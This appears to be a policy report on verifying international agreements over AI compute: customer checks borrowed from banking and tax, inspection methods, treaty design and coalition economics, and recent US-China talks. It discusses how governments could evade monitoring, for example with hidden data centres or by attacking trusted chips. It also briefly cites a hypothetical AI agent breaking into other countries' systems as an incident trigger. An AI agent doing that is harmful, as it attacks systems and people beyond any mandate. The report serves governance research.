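Proponents of compute checks borrow from both banking and tax. Egan and Heim take their list of identity documents from banking and see FATF as a model for a future international body. They would also treat customers from countries on FATF's list of high-risk jurisdictions as a possible warning sign. Al Ramiah and colleagues base their plan on the stages of tax collection. They compare a limit on compute to the tax code, customer checks and chip licences to an employer withholding tax from wages, and inspections of usage logs to a tax audit.

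Banking and AI data centres are most alike in how governments can force firms to comply. Banks need access to dollar payments and American investments, and data-centre operators need chips that mostly come from American designers. FATCA suggests that threatening such valuable access can make foreign firms comply without a treaty. But the threat works more slowly on operators. A bank can lose 30% of the next payment it receives, while an operator cut off from new chips keeps the ones it has. If it normally replaces a fifth of them each year, it still has 80% of its capacity a year later. By then it may have found a Chinese supplier, whereas banks in 2010 had no good substitute for the dollar.

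Leakage should be less of a problem for compute than it was for tax. A bank in a tax haven can accept another billion dollars by changing its accounts, but a data centre operator needs a building, a power supply and thousands of chips before it can take customers leaving a monitored provider. Even so, a customer can move a rented job within days if another provider has free chips. The warning from Johannesen and Zucman's study therefore applies mainly to countries that already have a lot of unmonitored capacity.

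Banking is a less useful guide to deciding what to report. Banks have had decades to learn the signs of money laundering, which hides the proceeds of crime, but training a large model is legal almost everywhere and there is no agreed list of suspicious signs. Company-formation firms did badly even with customers who fitted FATF's published descriptions of high risk, so a scheme that asked providers to judge suspicion would probably do no better. The Common Reporting Standard is a better model because banks report every foreign account that fits a definition, and a threshold in chip-hours would work the same way.

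Customer checks should be easier to oversee in AI compute than in company formation because there are fewer companies and large customers to track. The researchers had to find their 3,773 company-formation firms through Google, since many countries do not license them or even keep a list. By contrast, seven American companies own 78% of the world's AI compute, and their few very large customers are easy to count. Egan and Heim suggest that a government team could investigate some of those customers itself.

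Compute providers would still depend on the weakest part of the banking system, the company papers used to identify customers. When the Dutch provider in Johor checks the Dubai firm, those papers may have come from a company-formation agent that never asked for a passport. A criminal can buy a company set up this way for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars after about ten emails. Egan and Heim hoped that a US rule due to start in January 2024, which required companies to declare their owners, would help, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States.

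Other governments may remember the American exception better than any other part of this precedent. The United States pressed the world to identify the owners of companies and accounts, while American firms were among the easiest from which to buy an anonymous company and American banks' records mostly stayed in the country. The chip rule of November 2026 likewise sends records to Washington but does not cover data centres in the United States. Other governments accepted this imbalance in tax, partly because their banks had no choice and partly because they got a useful system among themselves. But a compute scheme without American records would miss most of the largest training runs.

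Banking and tax rules also mostly exposed private people and companies that governments wanted to catch. China and Russia could join FATF without revealing much about their own projects, and each has held its presidency. A list of the largest users of AI chips, by contrast, could include a government's own military and intelligence services.

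## Why are rival governments reluctant to open data centres to each other?

The risk of exposing secret government projects matters most between the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance a safety agreement would most need to verify. Each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither wants the other's officials in its data centres.

### What a foreign inspector could learn

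A trained AI model consists of its *weights*, or parameters, which are easy to carry away. At one byte each, the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 would fit on a portable drive the size of a matchbox. Anyone with a copy could run the model without having paid to train it. The data centre's machines also hold the developer's unpublished methods and its customers' data.

Some data centre customers may be governments. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a future treaty may have to cover that work too. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that later inspections cause less alarm.

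An inspector could learn much more than they need to check compliance. While checking whether a training run had crossed a threshold, they might also see how the developer connects its chips, or which agency uses the next hall. Monitoring equipment raises a similar worry. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a foreign device attached to the machines could have hidden functions for spying or sabotage.

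Baker and colleagues think a list of who owns which AI data centres is less sensitive than a record of what runs in them. An enemy could use the list to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. China would have another reason to withhold such a list today, because the list could help the US government find smuggled chips.

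A false declaration could do even more harm than a leak. If both governments promised to hold back and one secretly kept training larger models, it might gain a decisive lead in cyberattacks or weapons research before the other noticed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

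### What a check proves and what it exposes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says an ideal check would prove that a government is following the rules while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. Real checks either give weaker proof or put some of those secrets at risk, which Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security trade-off.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off can prevent an agreement. Suppose an agreement that both sides keep is worth 20 points to a government, which sees a 20% chance that its rival will cheat. Cheating does harm only if nobody catches it. The check itself costs points by exposing secrets:

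value of signing = 20 − 0.2 × (chance of missing a cheat) × (harm if missed) − cost of exposure

| Check | Chance of catching a cheat | Cost of exposure | Value if missed cheating costs 100 | Value if it costs 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| List of sites, compared with satellite pictures | 30% | 2 | 4 | −10 |
| Resident inspectors with full access | 95% | 25 | −6 | −7 |
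| Sealed devices that report only whether someone broke a rule | 80% | 4 | 12 | 8 |

Resident inspectors catch the most cheating, but the government would rather have no agreement than let them in. Even the weak check makes signing worthwhile when the harm from missed cheating is 100, but only the sealed devices do when it is 200. As AI becomes more powerful, missed cheating will probably do more harm, and an agreement will depend more on equipment that engineers have yet to develop.

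Governments have accepted imperfect checks before. Harack and colleagues quote George Shultz, the US secretary of state, who told senators in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" when he defended a treaty with the Soviet Union that banned a whole class of missiles. Data centres are harder to check than missiles, which are large objects that inspectors can count, because two identical racks of chips may be doing completely different things.

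### Six methods and how soon they could work

Baker and colleagues divide the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm: that the declared jobs are the ones that ran, that those jobs follow the rules, that the known data centres run no large undeclared jobs, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch 90% of the first three kinds of violation but only 30% of hidden data centres, the government will build a hidden data centre, and inspectors will have a 30% chance of catching it.

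Using several methods at once can greatly increase the chance of detecting a violation. Three independent methods that each have a 60% chance would together have a 94% chance. Baker and colleagues describe six methods that they consider largely independent, each of which could in principle cover all four claims. They compare how ready the methods are but give no dates, so the estimates in months and years below come from Harack and colleagues.

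| Method | Does it exist now? | Access it needs | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips that keep a signed record of what they ran | Partly. Some leading chips have suitable features, but these are probably hackable | Chips whose design both sides trust | Several years for new features to reach a meaningful share of chips |
| Devices that sample the data passing between chips | Not in a form ready for this use | The network inside the data centre. The strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work for simpler devices |
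| Power meters and other sensors, with trusted computers that repeat parts of the declared job | The parts exist, but the methods for detecting fakes are incomplete | Sensors on chips or racks, and the developer's code and data in a secure place | As above for the sensors. The analysis needs more research |
| Programmes for whistleblowers | Yes, in other fields | Regular private contact with staff | Could start soon |
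| Interviews with staff | Yes, in other fields | Staff, on agreed questions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Yes | No cooperation | In use already |

Whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence are the quickest methods because they need no new technology. A secret project is also hard to staff without leaks because it may need hundreds of people. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could choose a small, loyal group and watch them closely. This would weaken all three methods at once, so they are less independent than they look. And as AI takes over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people.

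Harack and colleagues combine several technical methods in a scheme that would reveal very little. It would work roughly like this for a Chinese developer that had promised to run a safety test on its model:

1. While the model trains, trusted hardware turns the code, the data and the weights into short codes, called *cryptographic commitments*. A commitment reveals nothing about the original, but changing a single number in the original would produce a different code.
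2. The inspectors keep the commitments. The developer keeps everything else.
3. The developer later loads the originals into a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
4. Computers there calculate the commitments again. If they match, the inspectors know they have the real model and not a harmless substitute.
5. The computers run the safety test, and only the result leaves the building.

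The last step protects the secrets. If the neutral centre released a single yes or no each day, it would give out 365 bits of information a year, while the weights of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 come to about 5.4 trillion bits.

The trusted hardware could be either new network devices or the confidential computing features that some leading chips already have. Harack and colleagues think confidential computing could spread quickly, but Baker and colleagues are more doubtful. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in these features from Intel and AMD, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certificate. If the chips prove too insecure, replacing 4 million of them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

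The doubts are especially strong between rivals. The UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a trial with the developer Anthropic, but both wanted it to succeed. A government determined to cheat has physical control of its chips and can pay experts to attack them for years. The United States would also have to trust chips from Huawei, and China would have to trust chips from Nvidia. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can fully examine an advanced chip without destroying it, so testing a sample would not prove the rest were clean.

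One proposal is to study housing military data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors would check the equipment, and the army would then move it to a secret location with the monitoring still running. But the army would still have to accept foreign-approved devices on machines it uses in wartime.

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. This is an informed judgement, but nobody has tested the technology against a hostile state, and the effort had barely begun when they made it. Baker and colleagues found that most of the research problems were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. One line of work on monitoring devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, about the price of 140 H100 chips.

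### A draft agreement with inspectors beside the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The aim is to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council.

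The members would first have to find the world's AI chips, using compulsory declarations, sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers, intelligence and inspections of suspicious sites. Operators would then move the chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to them, because the researchers think reliable checks probably require it. Inspections could become less frequent as chips with tamper-resistant monitoring became available.

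Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside these facilities. The thresholds partly explain the low limit. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, and about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for prohibition. A small laboratory could therefore carry out a run that needed approval without being noticed, but a forbidden run would take it years.

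Inspectors will sometimes be unable to tell what a group of chips is doing. In that case, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, Article VII of the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors keep checking that they stay off. A government can therefore keep its computations secret, but only by giving up the use of the chips. Confirming that a machine has no power is also much easier than confirming what it computes.

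The argument for such strict rules is that nothing weaker would make both powers stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company could catch up in about six months. They also write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%, and they think this risk justifies large sacrifices. Anyone who shares that estimate and expects superintelligence soon has good reason to accept resident inspectors.

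Others will think they would have to give up too much. The Indian laboratory's planned run of 10²⁵ FLOP would be ten times the limit, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about four times the limit. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, end the American lead and possibly leak sensitive information. They also admit that it would create some openings for authoritarian control, though they think the present course would create more.

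The power-off rule would also give governments a way to harm their rivals. At a dollar per chip-hour, switching off 10,000 H100s costs their owner $240,000 a day in lost rent. A hostile inspector could cause that loss just by claiming to be unsure, so the members would need a fast and neutral way to settle disputes. Governments would find the rule hardest to accept for military computing, where a shutdown at the wrong moment could do far worse harm than lost rent.

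The researchers know that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and they propose building up to the full agreement in stages. The early stages could be useful even to governments that reject the final goal, because locating chips and developing monitoring devices would also support much milder agreements.

### How inspectors got into chemical and nuclear plants

Private companies have opened sensitive sites to international inspectors before. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers ordinary chemical plants because some ingredients of nerve gas and mustard gas are also used to make pesticides, plastics and inks. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit plants in the United States, China and dozens of other countries.

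Chemical companies accepted inspections partly because they helped to design them. Industry representatives advised the negotiators, and in the late 1980s governments held trial inspections at working plants to find out what inspectors needed to see. Under the resulting rules, plants that handle riskier chemicals face more intrusive inspections. A medium-risk plant gets 48 hours' notice of a visit lasting up to 96 hours, while a lower-risk plant gets five days' notice of a 24-hour visit.

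A government that suspects another of cheating can also demand a *challenge inspection* almost anywhere, though by 2025 no government had ever done so. The convention's *managed access* rules let the inspected side protect secrets by covering equipment, logging off computers, removing papers and limiting chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present. The US law implementing the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds and forbids sending samples abroad for analysis.

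Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem at plants that enrich uranium for power stations. The companies that ran the plants feared that visitors would learn how their centrifuges worked, and governments feared this too, because the same machines can make material for bombs. In the early 1980s a group of countries with centrifuge technology agreed on a compromise with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls at about two hours' notice, a limited number of times a year and along an agreed route. They can see whether someone has rearranged the pipes to make bomb material, but they cannot study the machines. Brazil went further in 2004 and hid its centrifuges behind panels. After a dispute, the agency agreed to inspect with much of the machinery covered.

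Baker and colleagues borrow several of the IAEA's practices, including sealed cameras, escorts for inspectors and checks during construction for hidden rooms. They note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than its own work, which suggests that inspections alone would not be enough for AI either.

The compromises used at these plants are harder to copy in data centres. A chemist can test a sample for nerve gas without learning the recipe of the pesticide next to it. With AI, the company's main secrets are the model and its code, which are also what inspectors need to test. If the company covers them up, as Brazil covered its centrifuges, there is almost nothing left to inspect. That is why the AI proposals rely so heavily on sealed computers to carry out inspections.

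Inspecting a data centre a few times a year would prove little about what it is used for. Converting a chemical plant to another use takes time and leaves traces, but a data centre operator can replace one computing job with another in minutes. Inspectors would need continuous monitoring or records that nobody could alter.

The most important difference between nuclear inspections and AI monitoring is which countries would have to accept them. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by 1967, including the United States and China, joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without having to open their military programmes, and most inspections take place in countries that promised not to build bombs. An AI agreement would have to start with the two strongest countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent in this respect because it binds strong and weak states alike,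 but its members were giving up a weapon that most of them no longer wanted.

### What China and the United Nations have proposed

China has published its own plans for governing AI internationally. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for risk-based testing, a UN-based institution and respect for national sovereignty, and it objects to exclusive blocs and technological barriers. In July 2025 China added an action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The action plan describes data centres as infrastructure that countries should build, especially in the developing world. Neither document proposes that foreign inspectors check what runs in data centres.

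These priorities suit a country that the United States is trying to keep from buying advanced chips. They do not rule out monitoring, since testing models by level of risk would eventually raise the question of who checks the tests. But a government that counts sovereignty among its main principles will probably prefer to check the tests at home and share the results.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. A briefing does not commit governments to anything, and the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution. The UN's Scientific Advisory Board, which can advise but cannot send anyone into a data centre, has been more specific about verification. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief in which the board describes verification as independent confirmation of how developers train their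 systems, what the systems can do and whether safety tests were done properly.

### From an incident channel to "joint guardrails"

The two governments have made more progress in direct talks. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents.

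Even a channel for warning each other about AI incidents needs some of the same arrangements as monitoring. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents at home, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Companies would have to disclose such a failure after it happened, which is a much smaller requirement than disclosing every large training run in advance. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

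On 10 November, before the next meeting, Bessent said that the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging methods would help each side test its own models, but neither could tell from the exchange whether the other had done the tests.

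Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the time of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit and on the same day that the new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

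The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. When he discussed data centres at the same press conference, he urged American communities to accept more of them and said he would not allow American companies to build them abroad. None of the reported commitments gives either side access to the other's data centres or a way to check compliance.

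VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. He argued that cooperation is difficult because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. The November announcement went a little further than he expected, at least in its wording.

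The most concrete result from Shenzhen was an agreement between the two presidents, reported by Bessent, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither government could easily confirm that the other was keeping this promise, because the evidence would be inside the other's command systems. Harack and colleagues rate agreements on AI weapons as the hardest to verify, with only limited checks possible even after five years of serious work.

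## How many participants are enough?

Neither the United States nor China has offered the other access to its data centres, so a monitoring arrangement would probably start with only part of the world's AI compute. Whether that is enough depends on whether the organisers take critical mass to mean enough participants to make the arrangement *effective* or enough to make it *stable*. It is effective when the compute outside it is too little or too scattered for the activity it aims to catch, and stable when members gain by staying and outsiders gain by joining. A group of friendly countries could stay together for decades while somebody trains a dangerous model elsewhere, and an arrangement that covers almost every machine could collapse within a year if each member would do better to leave.

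### A million chips outside

Suppose that an arrangement covers 95% of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents. About a million remain outside. At 40% of their peak, 10,000 H100s reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a month, so the remainder is a hundred times what one such run needs. But nobody can use those chips for a large run unless enough of them are together, or at least linked:

| How the million chips are grouped | Number of groups | Time for one group to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
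| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All together | 1 | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 in each group | 100 | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 1,000 in each group | 1,000 | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 100 in each group | 10,000 | 8 years | 79 years |

The concentration of the uncovered chips matters more than the percentage covered. If 95% of chips were covered but the rest were all in one place, the coverage would be almost worthless to a monitor looking for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the rest were split into groups of 100, the monitor would catch nearly everything that matters. Even 99% coverage could be worse than 80%. At 99%, the remaining 200,000 chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in a day and a half if one developer had them all. At 80%, four million chips would remain, but if they were split into groups of 100, each group would need eight years.

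Keeping chips far apart gives only partial protection, because developers can now train one model at several sites. Eight linked groups of 1,250 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 43 days, even if they lost a third of their efficiency. A monitor therefore has to estimate how many chips one organisation could buy, rent or link, as well as count those in each building.

The number of participants needed also depends on what the agreement forbids. Among the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the lowest limit on training is 10²⁴ FLOP and the highest is 10²⁷. A secret project would need about 80 H100s to reach the lower limit in a year and about 79,000 to reach the higher one. Outsiders have a reasonable chance of finding 79,000 chips, but they could easily miss 80, which would fit in a small room.

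Koopmanschap and Barten call the level at which a method stops working its *enforcement breaking point*. They divide the monitor's work into three tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit falls. Inspectors can watch known chips one at a time however low the limit is. The limit has to fall as training becomes more efficient, so coverage that is sufficient in the first year of an agreement may be too little by the fifth.

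### When joining starts to pay

Operators and governments also have to want to join, and their willingness can depend on how many others already have. A simple model shows how, using invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that joining costs an operator 5% of its revenue, for staff, delays and customers who dislike questions. Staying out costs 20% of revenue multiplied by the share of the market inside, because members avoid doing business with outsiders. Joining pays if:

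20% × share of the market inside > 5%

Joining costs an operator less than staying out once more than 25% of the market has joined. Take an operator with revenue of $100 million. If 20% of the market has joined, staying out costs it $4 million and joining costs $5 million, so it stays out. Members make the same calculation and leave, until none remain. If 30% has joined, staying out costs $6 million, so the operator joins. That raises the cost of staying out for the others, and they join too. The organisers therefore have to bring in the first quarter of the market by some other means, such as a law or a promise by several large operators to start on the same day.

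Small changes to the assumptions move this tipping point a long way:

| Case | Joining costs | Staying out costs | Joining pays when the share inside is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic case | 5% | 20% × share | Above 25% |
| Members refund part of the cost of the checks | 3% | 20% × share | Above 15% |
| A government subsidises operators that do no checks | 5% | 20% × share, minus a 3% subsidy | Above 40% |
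| Members lose 1% of their revenue to outsiders | 6% | 20% × share, minus the business gained | Between 32% and 93% |
| A holdout with 30% of the market supplies the outsiders | 5% | 7% × share | Above 71%, which is out of reach |

In the case with leakage, participation has an upper limit because the customers who leave move to an ever smaller group of outsiders. The lost business adds 1% to each outsider's revenue when half the market has joined, and 9% when 90% has joined. Beyond about 93%, being one of the last places without checks is so profitable that the remaining operators stay out. They would hold 7% of the world's AI compute, or about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The arrangement would be stable, but it might not be effective if a few companies owned those chips.

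In reality, the last outsiders could take those customers only if they had spare chips, which members might refuse to sell them. But the bottom row includes a large holdout that offers outsiders chips and customers of its own, so they would lose little if members shut them out. Even if everyone else joined, the agreement would cover only 70% of the market, and joining would still not be worthwhile. China could become this kind of holdout if its chip makers had enough to export.

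### Why large treaties often achieve little

The model assumes a penalty for staying out. Economists who study environmental treaties began with the harder case, in which there is no penalty because countries breathe the same air whether or not they sign. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) examines agreements that no outside authority can enforce, so each country stays only if it is better off staying. In both of its mathematical models, such agreements do little better than no cooperation when many countries share the resource.

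A simpler example, again with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose there are 100 countries. Monitoring its own data centres costs a country 5 points, and the lower risk is worth 2 points to *every* country, including itself. If all 100 do it, each gains:

100 × 2 − 5 = 195 points

But any one of them could save 5 points by stopping, and would lose only 2. In a group of three, each member gains 3 × 2 − 5 = 1 point. If one left, the other two would each be losing a point and would give up too, leaving it with nothing, so the group is stable. A group of four is unstable because each member gains 3 points by staying but would gain 6 by leaving, since the other three would carry on. The agreement settles at three members out of 100, and nearly all of the possible benefit is lost.

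Larger agreements can be stable when there is less to gain. If each country's monitoring were worth only 0.06 points to every country, an agreement would need 84 members to leave each of them better off, and then by only 0.04 points. None of them would leave, because the rest would then abandon the agreement. A long list of signatories may therefore mean that the agreement requires very little of its members.

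There are several objections to applying this example to AI. It treats all countries as equal, whereas a few hold most of the compute. The United States might gain enough from monitoring its own data centres to do it regardless of what others did. Governments also care about their reputation and usually keep the treaties they sign. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett accepts that the record of compliance is very good, but suggests that countries may only be agreeing to do what they would have done anyway.

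An agreement between two countries has a better chance of lasting than one among three. If the United States and China deal with each other year after year, each can deter the other from cheating by threatening to resume large training runs. With three or more countries, Barrett argues, that threat may not be credible, because after one country cheats, the others may prefer to negotiate a new deal rather than carry out a punishment that also hurts them. This favours starting with the two main rivals, as long as each can detect the other's cheating.

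Barrett also describes a choice between "narrow but deep" and "broad but shallow" treaties. He prefers breadth where wider participation lowers the total cost, as it does for climate change. A broad and shallow compute agreement might only require every country to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, while a narrow and deep one might put inspectors in American and Chinese data centres. Breadth is more valuable for customer checks, because customers can move to another country. If only a few countries have enough chips to break a ban on training, strict checks in those countries are more valuable than wider participation.

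### Penalties for staying out

If outsiders free-ride, benefiting from other countries' efforts without contributing, members can try to penalise them. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) found that without penalties only coalitions that did very little were stable, while small trade penalties on outsiders could hold a large coalition together. The penalty is a uniform tariff on everything members import from non-members. In *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he blames free-riding for the failure of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty to limit greenhouse gases. He writes that its commitments died quietly at the end of 2012.

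Penalties can make Barrett's case more like the operator model above, so that once enough countries have joined, each of the others wants to join too. Barrett adds that a penalty large enough to stop a member from leaving will also stop it from cheating, since leaving is the largest breach it can commit. For AI, this holds only if the other members notice the cheating, because a government that stays in and hides a data centre is harder to punish than one that announces its departure.

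The penalty also has to be credible, because refusing to trade hurts both sides. Barrett thinks the ozone treaty's trade restrictions were credible because members feared that production of the banned chemicals would move to non-members, so restricting trade protected their own companies. Cloud companies inside a compute agreement would have the same reason to support penalties, but chip makers would probably oppose them because they would lose sales. China could retaliate by restricting exports of materials that other countries need, such as rare earths.

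Fairness is another difficulty. Barrett argues that members should penalise free-riders, but not countries that have no interest in the problem, unless members also help those countries with the cost. He thinks trade restrictions of this kind probably breach the international rule against discriminating between countries. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), he warns that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases. Governments could divide AI monitoring in the same way, with one agreement on the location of chips, another on customer checks and a third on incidents. A country that rejected inspectors could then still join the agreements that did not require them.

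### Rules on when a treaty starts

Governments can protect themselves against acting alone by agreeing that a treaty takes effect only after enough others have ratified it. Three treaties did this in different ways:

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, 1987 | 11 ratifications, from countries with at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986 | In force since January 1989; every UN member later joined |
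| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 65 ratifications, and at least two years after opening for signature | In force since April 1997; 193 members |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ratification by all of 44 named countries | Still not in force; nine of the 44 are missing, including the United States, China, India and Russia |

The Montreal rule made the largest consumers' participation necessary without giving any small country a veto. Other things also helped the treaty succeed. The threat of trade restrictions made it costly to stay out, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries' costs, after which China and India joined. When Russia later threatened not to comply, according to Barrett, the other members got it to back down by hinting that they would restrict trade with it.

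The Chemical Weapons Convention could have started without the United States and Russia, which had by far the largest declared stocks of chemical weapons. Neither had ratified it by October 1996, when Hungary became the 65th country to do so, which set the start date. That date put pressure on both countries. The convention restricts trade in some chemicals with non-members, so American chemical companies lobbied for ratification. The US Senate approved it days before it took effect in April 1997, and Russia ratified it later that year.

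The test-ban negotiators wanted to bind every country able to build nuclear weapons, so they required all 44 to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. India objected in 1996 to being one of the 44 and has never signed. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty's monitoring network operates anyway, and its stations detected all six North Korean nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. But inspectors cannot visit a suspicious site until the treaty takes effect.

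Like the Montreal Protocol, a compute agreement could take effect only once its members account for a set share of the world total, in this case of AI compute. Visuals for Humans' rough estimates put 77.6% of mapped capacity in the United States and 10.8% in China. With a two-thirds threshold, the agreement could start without China but not without the United States. With a 90% threshold, either country could block it, because all the others together hold only 89.2% without China. The estimates leave out many Chinese sites, so governments would first have to agree on how to measure the shares, knowing how the result would affect their own bargaining positions.

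### Four groups that could start

An arrangement could begin with companies or countries. The shares below are based on Epoch AI's estimates of who owned the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They assume that members include their sites abroad in the arrangement.

| Possible core | Coverage | What stays outside | Who gains by staying out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven American companies | 78% | 4.5 million H100-equivalents | Smaller providers that take customers who avoid checks |
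| Countries in the chip supply chain | Almost all new advanced chips | Chips already sold, and Chinese production | Chinese chip makers, and owners of existing chips |
| The United States and its allies | 78% to 94% | At least 1.1 million in China, plus smuggled chips | China, and neutral host countries |
| The United States and China | 83% to 91% | 1.8 to 3.4 million, among many owners | Neutral host countries that want investment |

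The American companies would be easiest to bring together, but the customers with the most to hide would be the most likely to move to a provider outside the group.

The supply-chain group has an unusual strength in that it works only if nearly all its members take part. None can expect the others to carry on without it, which is also what held the three countries together in the example based on Barrett's theory. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies from South Korea and the United States make the fast memory that AI chips need. But these countries would bear the cost in lost exports, and tracking new chips would leave those already sold untracked.

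An agreement among allies could cover more compute than one between the United States and China, yet be less effective for safety, because the compute left out would be mostly in one country, where leading developers could use it. A tenth of the chips that Chinese companies bought through official channels could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 26 days. At the low end of its range, a US-China agreement would leave out more chips, but those chips would be spread among many owners. An official enforcing export controls, however, would naturally choose the allied group.

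The remaining computing power may not stay scattered. The National describes plans announced in 2025 for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At roughly 1 kilowatt per H100, the campus could power five million H100s, more than the total owned at the end of 2025 by everyone outside China and the seven American companies. If a campus of that size stayed outside an agreement between the United States and China, the agreement could become ineffective within a few years. American ownership of the chips would reduce that risk.

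Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years, so their draft agreement has to bring in all other countries. They think the two powers could get nearly all other states to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and by sanctioning those that refuse. Only the two powers would sit on the executive council at first, partly because a small group can change the rules quickly.

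This seems plausible if both powers are equally determined. It is less clear what would persuade China to join a group that the United States had already formed with its allies. Export controls already deny China many advanced chips. If joining did not lift those controls, China would take on the burden of monitoring and still be denied the chips. An American offer to sell more chips in return would give China a reason to join, but the United States would have to relax a policy that it tightened in November 2026.

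*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body. The number of governments is a poor measure of how much compute an agreement would cover. Without the United States, any such group could include at most 22% of the world's AI compute by ownership, though its members could also regulate American companies' data centres on their own territory. They could also make access to their markets depend on compliance, which might give them more influence over developers than their own data centres do.

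### Certifying countries instead of companies

A core group also needs a way to decide which countries meet its standards. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than individual companies or models. Malaysia, for example, would be certified if its laws and enforcement met the common standard, and would then oversee its own data centres. Certified countries could refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could stop exporting advanced chips to them.

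The proposal suits governments that do not want foreign inspectors in their companies' buildings, because the organisation mainly examines the government, much as FATF does for money laundering. As in the operator model, joining becomes more valuable as membership grows, because a certificate matters far more when all of a country's main trading partners ask for it than when only three countries do.

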